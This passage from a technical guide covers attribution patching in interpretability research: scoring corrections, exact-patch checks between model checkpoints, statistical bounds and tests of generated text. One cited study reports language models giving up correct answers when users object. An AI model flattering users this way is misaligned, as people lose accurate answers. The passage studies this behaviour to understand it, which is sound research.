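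For single heads, however, *When Attribution Patching Lies* found that GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the GPT-2 name task, GIM's error on the top five heads was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for plain attribution patching. But in a separate test on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%.

The reversal happens mainly because GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components together. With attention self-repair, for example, an accurate estimate of either token's individual effect is zero, but a circuit that leaves out both tokens loses their information. A method that gives both tokens high scores therefore finds a better circuit. Even ranking edges by exact patching of each one can produce a worse circuit than GIM. On the multiple-choice task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, this ranking gave a CPR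 of 0.85, compared with 2.47 for GIM.

Multi-step HVP improved both CPR and CMD over EAP and EAP-IG in five of six benchmark settings. GIM's published CPR is higher than multi-step HVP's in five of the six settings and about equal in the other. When comparing two checkpoints, a researcher who plans to patch heads one at a time should therefore start with plain scores and exact checks. GIM might be better for choosing a group of components to copy together, but its halving rule would need testing first.

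### Learning the errors from exact patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026) takes a more empirical approach, called Guided-AP. It measures some of the errors and uses them to correct the scores of components it hasn't patched. On a single prompt, it works on one layer of neurons at a time:

1. Compute the plain score of every neuron.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their scores, divide them into eight equal groups and draw 64 neurons evenly from the groups.
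3. Patch these 64 exactly and find their median error, the exact effect minus the score.
4. Patch the 192 highest-scoring of the other neurons exactly.
5. Add the median error to the scores of all the remaining neurons.

The sample of 64 has to be representative. When the researchers took the median error from the highest-scoring neurons instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

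Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with spending the same time on exact patches of the largest scores. The table gives results for the name task in Gemma-2-9B, where each layer has 14,336 neurons. Relative error is the total error divided by the total size of the exact effects.

| Method | Relative error | Seconds per layer |
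|---|---|---|
| Plain attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the largest scores | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| AtP\* with exact patches | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| One HVP step on 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five HVP steps on 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Four path slopes on 256 neurons | 1.31% | 74 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five HVP steps took longer than patching the entire layer exactly. Two of Guided-AP's three authors also developed the HVP correction, so the test was probably fair to it.

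Plain scores were already within 1.5% in this test, and both Guided-AP and the simpler alternative found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Adding the same number to every unpatched neuron's signed score can't change how those neurons rank by that score. Guided-AP is therefore more useful for estimating the size of many small effects than for finding the largest ones.

The sample also needs precise measurements. Every exact effect is measured relative to the same unpatched metric, so a rounding error in that metric shifts them all equally and looks like a shared gradient error. When the researchers rescored Gemma's results on the name task against a more precise reading of the output, the improvement fell from 17.4% to 10.1%. It rose back to 16.3% when they also used the more precise reading for the exact patches behind the estimates.

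Over many prompts, Guided-AP can instead estimate each head's average error. The researchers made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts in each setting and added each measured head's mean error to its average score on new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the average scores by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, probably because the measurements over-represented prompts on which a head had scored high. Where the correction helped, it had to be used on roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the time spent on the measurements. With the 500 prompts assumed for the moral-feedback model, patching the highest-scoring heads exactly would probably be a better use of that time.

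Guided-AP would be the easiest of these methods to use between checkpoints, because it does not depend on why the scores are wrong. The researcher would take the exact measurements by copying activations from one checkpoint into the other. The method may even work well after narrow fine-tuning, since a constant offset between the two models could produce errors that recur on every prompt. However, a cross-model patch can disrupt the recipient model, and Guided-AP would treat that damage as gradient error and add it to the scores of unpatched heads or neurons.

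## How should the scores be checked against exact patching?

Published accuracy tests of attribution patching compare two prompts in one model, so a researcher comparing two checkpoints has to test the scores on those checkpoints. The check has seven steps:

1. Copy a model's activations into itself and confirm that the metric does not change.
2. Patch the highest-scoring components exactly.
3. Patch a random sample of low-scoring components exactly, to look for effects the scan missed.
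4. Compare the scores with the exact effects by sign, size, rank correlation and overlap at the top of the list.
5. Swap donor and recipient and repeat the comparison.
6. Patch the top components together, and compare the result with random sets from the same layers.
7. Apply the joint patch while the model writes freely, on prompts that played no part in choosing the components.

The first five steps test the gradient estimate, and the last two test whether the chosen components matter for the behaviour. Even a perfect estimate of the effects of single patches can't guarantee that they do.

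### Testing the code

Copying a model's activations into itself should leave the metric unchanged, but a bug that stops the code from patching anything would have the same result, so a test that should change the metric is also worth adding. If fine-tuning left the final normalisation and the output matrix unchanged, copying the fine-tuned model's whole residual stream after the last layer into the base model must reproduce the fine-tuned model's metric. On the diary prompt, this should raise the base model's metric from −1 to 3.

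Another test distinguishes programming errors from curvature. It adds a small fraction $t$ of the activation difference to the recipient's activation, then divides the change in the metric by $t$. If the gradient is correct, the result must approach the attribution score as $t$ shrinks. In the earlier attention example, the score was 0.32, but the full patch raised the metric by 2.59. Adding 1% of the difference raises the metric by 0.0033, and dividing by 0.01 gives 0.33. The gradient is therefore correct, and the disagreement comes from curvature. Measuring changes this small requires 32-bit precision.

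### Which components to patch

Scanning the moral-feedback model's 1,056 components on 100 prompts would take 300 passes with gradients (two forward and one backward per prompt), while an exact scan would take 105,600 patched runs. A researcher could check the gradient scores with 15,000 runs by exactly patching 150 components: the 50 with the largest absolute scores and 100 drawn at random from the rest.

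Kramár and colleagues use "verification" to mean patching components in descending order of score. This can't find an important component near the bottom of the list, so the random sample is needed.

The number of neurons that need exact patches depends on the behaviour. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports how many must be patched, in order of score, to reduce the total error in a Gemma-2-9B layer to 1% of the total effect size. With pairs of prompts, it took 32 of the layer's 14,336 neurons for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for the name task and 5,664 for factual completion.

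If none of the 100 random components has a large effect, the researcher can limit how many large effects remain. If a share $q$ of the low-ranked components had one, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them with probability

$$(1-q)^{100}.$$

This is about 5% when $q$ is 0.03, so we can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the low-ranked components have a large effect. The researcher should set the threshold for a large effect, such as 5% of the gap between the checkpoints, before looking at the results.

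Three per cent of 1,006 low-ranked components is still about 30. If only one of the 1,006 were important, the sample would include it about 10% of the time. So a clean sample is good evidence that the scan isn't missing many important components, but it does little to rule out one missed crucial head.

For heads and MLP layers, it may be better to patch every component on fewer prompts. Patching all 1,056 components on ten prompts takes 10,560 runs, which leaves 4,440 runs in the same budget, enough to patch 49 components on the other 90 prompts. This design tests every component, though it can underrate one that matters on only a few prompts.

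Either way, the researcher should also patch a few components whose activations changed a lot but whose scores are low, because saturated attention produces that pattern. The 3% limit doesn't apply to these components because they aren't a random sample.

### How AtP\* bounds the effects it missed

A random sample is much less useful for neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 of them, and 3% of that is nearly 14,000. Kramár and colleagues limit the size of any missed effect by patching many low-ranked components at once:

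1. Set aside the highest-scoring components, such as the top 1,024.
2. Choose a random set from the rest, including each component with a small probability $p$, such as 1% or 3%.
3. Patch the whole set on a randomly chosen pair of prompts and record the effect.
4. Repeat with many random sets.
5. For each component, subtract the average effect of the sets without it from the average effect of the sets with it.
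6. Find the smallest effect size $\theta$ that the data rule out for every component.

The last step uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose variances may differ. For one component, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{i}_+ - \bar{i}_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/n_+ + s_-^2/n_-}},$$

where $\bar{i}_+$ and $\bar{i}_-$ are the average effects of the sets with and without the component, $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of sets. A large $t$ is evidence that the component's effect is smaller than $\theta$. The bound is the smallest $\theta$ at which even the component with the weakest evidence passes the test.

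The method is efficient because every run provides information about every component. Between two checkpoints, the components in each random set would take the donor's activations on the same prompt. Suppose each component is in a set with probability $p = 3\%$ and the effects of the sets have a standard deviation of 0.3. After 3,300 runs, each component has appeared in about 100 sets, and the standard error of its estimated effect is about 0.03.

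Even if none of the 1,006 low-ranked components had any effect, the largest estimate would probably be about 3.4 standard errors from zero by chance. The 95% bound would then be about $(3.4+1.6)\times 0.03 = 0.15$, or 4% of the gap in the diary example. Patching 100 components separately on 100 prompts takes three times as many runs and doesn't bound the effects of the other 906.

Kramár and colleagues tested the bound on pairs of prompts in Pythia-12B, at confidence levels from 90% to 99.9%. In one case, AtP\* had missed a large effect, and they found it fairly early. In another, AtP\* had missed no large effect, and the bound kept tightening as they added runs.

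The method assumes that the effect of patching a set is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects. If components interact in pairs, each estimate is off by $p$ times the component's total interaction with the others. For the two heads with the metric $-1+4AB$, the method would estimate an effect of $0.03\times 4 = 0.12$ for each head at $p = 0.03$, although patching either head alone into the base model has no effect. Another reason to keep $p$ small is that patching dozens of activations from another checkpoint could disrupt the recipient model.

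The t-test also assumes that the effects are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a bootstrap, which resamples the observed effects, may be more reliable but needs more compute.

### What each agreement measure hides

The score and the exact effect should come from the same prompts, so that any disagreement is due to the estimate rather than to different samples. More than one measure of agreement is needed, because any one of them can look good when the scores are bad in some important way.

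**Sign agreement** is the share of components whose score and exact effect have the same sign. It should include only components whose exact effect is larger than the measurement error, since the sign of a near-zero effect is mostly noise.

The total absolute error divided by the total absolute size of the exact effects shows whether the scores have the right magnitude. If every score were exactly half the true effect, the signs, correlations and top of the ranking would be perfect, but this ratio would be 50%. In this measure, thousands of neurons with tiny effects can outweigh the few that matter.

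**Correlation.** Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the scores and effects follow a straight line, and one component can determine it. Suppose 99 heads have scores unrelated to their exact effects, both with a standard deviation of 0.02, and one head has a score and an effect of 1. The correlation across all 100 heads is 0.96, even though the scores don't predict the effects of the other 99.

Spearman's $\rho$ compares ranks instead, so the many components with near-zero effects dominate it. If a scan orders the 1,056 components correctly, except that it puts the five with the largest effects in places 501 to 505, $\rho$ is still 0.994, but a shortlist of the top 50 would miss all five.

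**Overlap at the top** is the share of the true top $k$ components that also appear in the scan's top $k$. It would reveal the error in the last example, but it ignores size, and a tiny difference near the cutoff can change which components are included. Sun and colleagues use it to test their weight-based scores, with the top 20 heads and top 1,000 neurons.

Measuring overlap also requires exact patching of every component, even if only on ten prompts, because a researcher who has patched only 150 components doesn't know which ones belong in the true top five. Those 150 also give a distorted correlation for the whole model unless each randomly chosen component is weighted by the number it represents, which is about ten.

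In single models, the scores can rank heads well and still be far from the exact effects. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the highest rank correlation was a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.72, for factual completion in Gemma-2-2B. $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so the scan ordered about 86% of the pairs of heads correctly. Yet its scores for the five most important heads were off by an average of 52% of the range of exact effects. Across 14 model-task combinations, this error ranged from 7% to 69%.

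In GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing a later year, the scan's top five heads overlapped with the true top five by 70% on average. The multi-step curvature correction raised this to 83%.

### A case where the agreement vanished

Good agreement with exact patching in one model doesn't guarantee it in another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They changed the instruction, for example by replacing "left" with "right" or deleting it. Within each model, they patched one layer's attention output at a time, using the error in the predicted movement as the metric.

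| Model | Pearson's $r$ | Spearman's $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

For π0.5, the scores were barely correlated with the exact effects. The reported p-value of 0.49 implies about 60 comparisons. If these were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation $r$ would run from about −0.16 to 0.33, so the sample is large enough to rule out good agreement.

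Some of the worst errors came from instructions with reversed directions. In four layers, the scores were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were between −0.05 and −0.35. The scores had the wrong sign and were at least 38 times too small. Leaving out these instructions improved the ranking a little but barely changed Pearson's $r$, so they weren't the only source of error.

These patches covered a whole layer's attention output, and scores for single heads might have been better. But the same kind of patch worked very well in GR00T, and the results do not explain why the two models differ. Researchers should therefore test the method on each new fine-tuned model before trusting it there.

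### Swapping donor and recipient

Because the reverse patch uses a different gradient, good agreement in one direction is weak evidence about the other.

Kramár and colleagues saw such a difference when patching between two prompts. On the name task in Pythia-12B, AtP\* performed notably worse when they copied activations from the clean prompt into the corrupted one than when they did the reverse. They had no satisfactory explanation. Between checkpoints, the closest equivalent to copying from clean to corrupted is copying from the fine-tuned model into the base. If only one direction can be checked, it should be the one that the final claim depends on.

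### Patching the top components together

Patching components one at a time does not show what they do as a group. Patching them together tests this directly, and patching random sets shows how much of the effect any group of that size would produce. The random sets should have the same number of components in each layer as the chosen set, because a layer's position can affect how much its components influence the answer.

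The number of random sets matters too. Haseeb and Tahir's top five heads beat all ten of their random sets, but a set chosen at random would do that one time in 11. With 19 random sets, the chance falls to one in 20. A joint patch takes one run per prompt however many components it contains, so testing the chosen set and 19 random sets on 100 prompts takes only 2,000 runs.

With the 15,000 single patches included and everything repeated in the other direction, the check takes 34,000 patched runs, compared with 211,200 for exact scans in both directions.

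Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, studied why models give up a correct answer when a user disagrees. In each of four models, they scored components by comparing a prompt that contained the user's objection with one that didn't, then copied the top components' activations together from the run with the objection into the run without it. They did the same for evidence that leads a model to correct a wrong answer.

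On questions about people, places and works, the top 5,000 components reproduced 63% to 85% of the shift between the right and wrong answers. These are a small part of each model, which has between 229,376 and 458,752 MLP neurons. Random sets reproduced close to none of the shift, whether Ma and colleagues matched them by layer or drew them from the whole model. This is good evidence that the scores identify influential components.

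The test doesn't show that the individual scores were accurate, because a few large errors could go unnoticed in a group of 5,000. Random neurons are also an easy baseline to beat, since most neurons have almost no effect on any given answer. The 5,000 neurons whose activations changed most would be a harder baseline, and comparing against them would show whether the gradient had added anything.

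The components were also not specific to yielding under pressure. On the same questions, 26% to 47% of the top 5,000 neurons for yielding were also in the top 5,000 for accepting evidence, compared with 1% to 2% by chance. For the moral-feedback model, a useful control would be the top-scoring components for another behaviour that fine-tuning changed.

### Testing free generation

The last step tests whether a change in the metric corresponds to a change in the text the model generates. Loos and Eberle warn that a measure based on next-token probabilities may not match the behaviour a model expresses, so they counted how often each behaviour appeared in sampled answers after exchanging the cache between two checkpoints.

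They used 43 to 150 evaluation prompts per task and sampled 20 answers to each, giving 860 to 3,000 answers per reported rate. Because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, they calculated the uncertainty by resampling prompts, not individual answers. For example, with 50 prompts, 20 answers to each and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. Adding prompts would reduce the uncertainty much more than adding answers per prompt.

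The prompts must be new because the top components depend partly on which prompts were used in the scan. For the moral-feedback model, the researcher could ask about acts that appeared in neither the scan nor the exact patches. A judge could then rate the answers without knowing which came from a patched model.

The judge should also record whether each answer makes sense. Loos and Eberle had a language model grade coherence on some tasks and searched all the answers for repetition loops. Without such a check, a patched model that had stopped producing sentences would look like one that had only stopped saying "wrong".

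### What to do when the check fails

The best first check is to apply 1% of the patch and see whether the metric changes by about 1% of the score. If it doesn't, the likely cause is a programming error or rounding. If it does, but the effect of the full patch doesn't match the score, the activation difference is too large for a linear approximation to be accurate.

The researcher can make the patch smaller by scoring heads instead of whole attention layers, or single tokens instead of the full prompt. After narrow fine-tuning, subtracting the constant offset between the two models' activations would also shrink the activation difference on every prompt. Each option slightly changes what the scores measure. For example, subtracting the offset can leave out a real effect of training.

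Correcting the estimate makes sense when most signs are right and the errors have a recognisable source. For instance, if the missed components are mainly queries and keys, recomputing the attention weights should help. The researcher can use the reliability score to find further components to patch, but the estimates for components it doesn't flag may still be wrong. The researcher should test any correction on exact patches that weren't used to choose it, since otherwise it may only fit the errors already found.

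If the correlation is near zero, as it was in π0.5, or the random sample contains several large effects, the scan is no longer a sensible way to choose components. Exact patching can be used instead, since it takes little enough compute to be practical for layers and often for heads.

For neurons, Kramár and colleagues propose a search that uses less compute and no gradients. It divides the neurons into random blocks, patches each block exactly, and then tests individual neurons only in the blocks with the largest effects. With blocks of 250, the first stage on Llama-3.1-8B would take about 1,835 runs per prompt if each neuron's patch covered all tokens. The effects of two important neurons in the same block can still cancel, so it is worth repeating the search with different blocks.

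If the exact patch makes the recipient model's output incoherent, the researcher needs to find a smaller patch that keeps the output coherent before trying to improve the scores.
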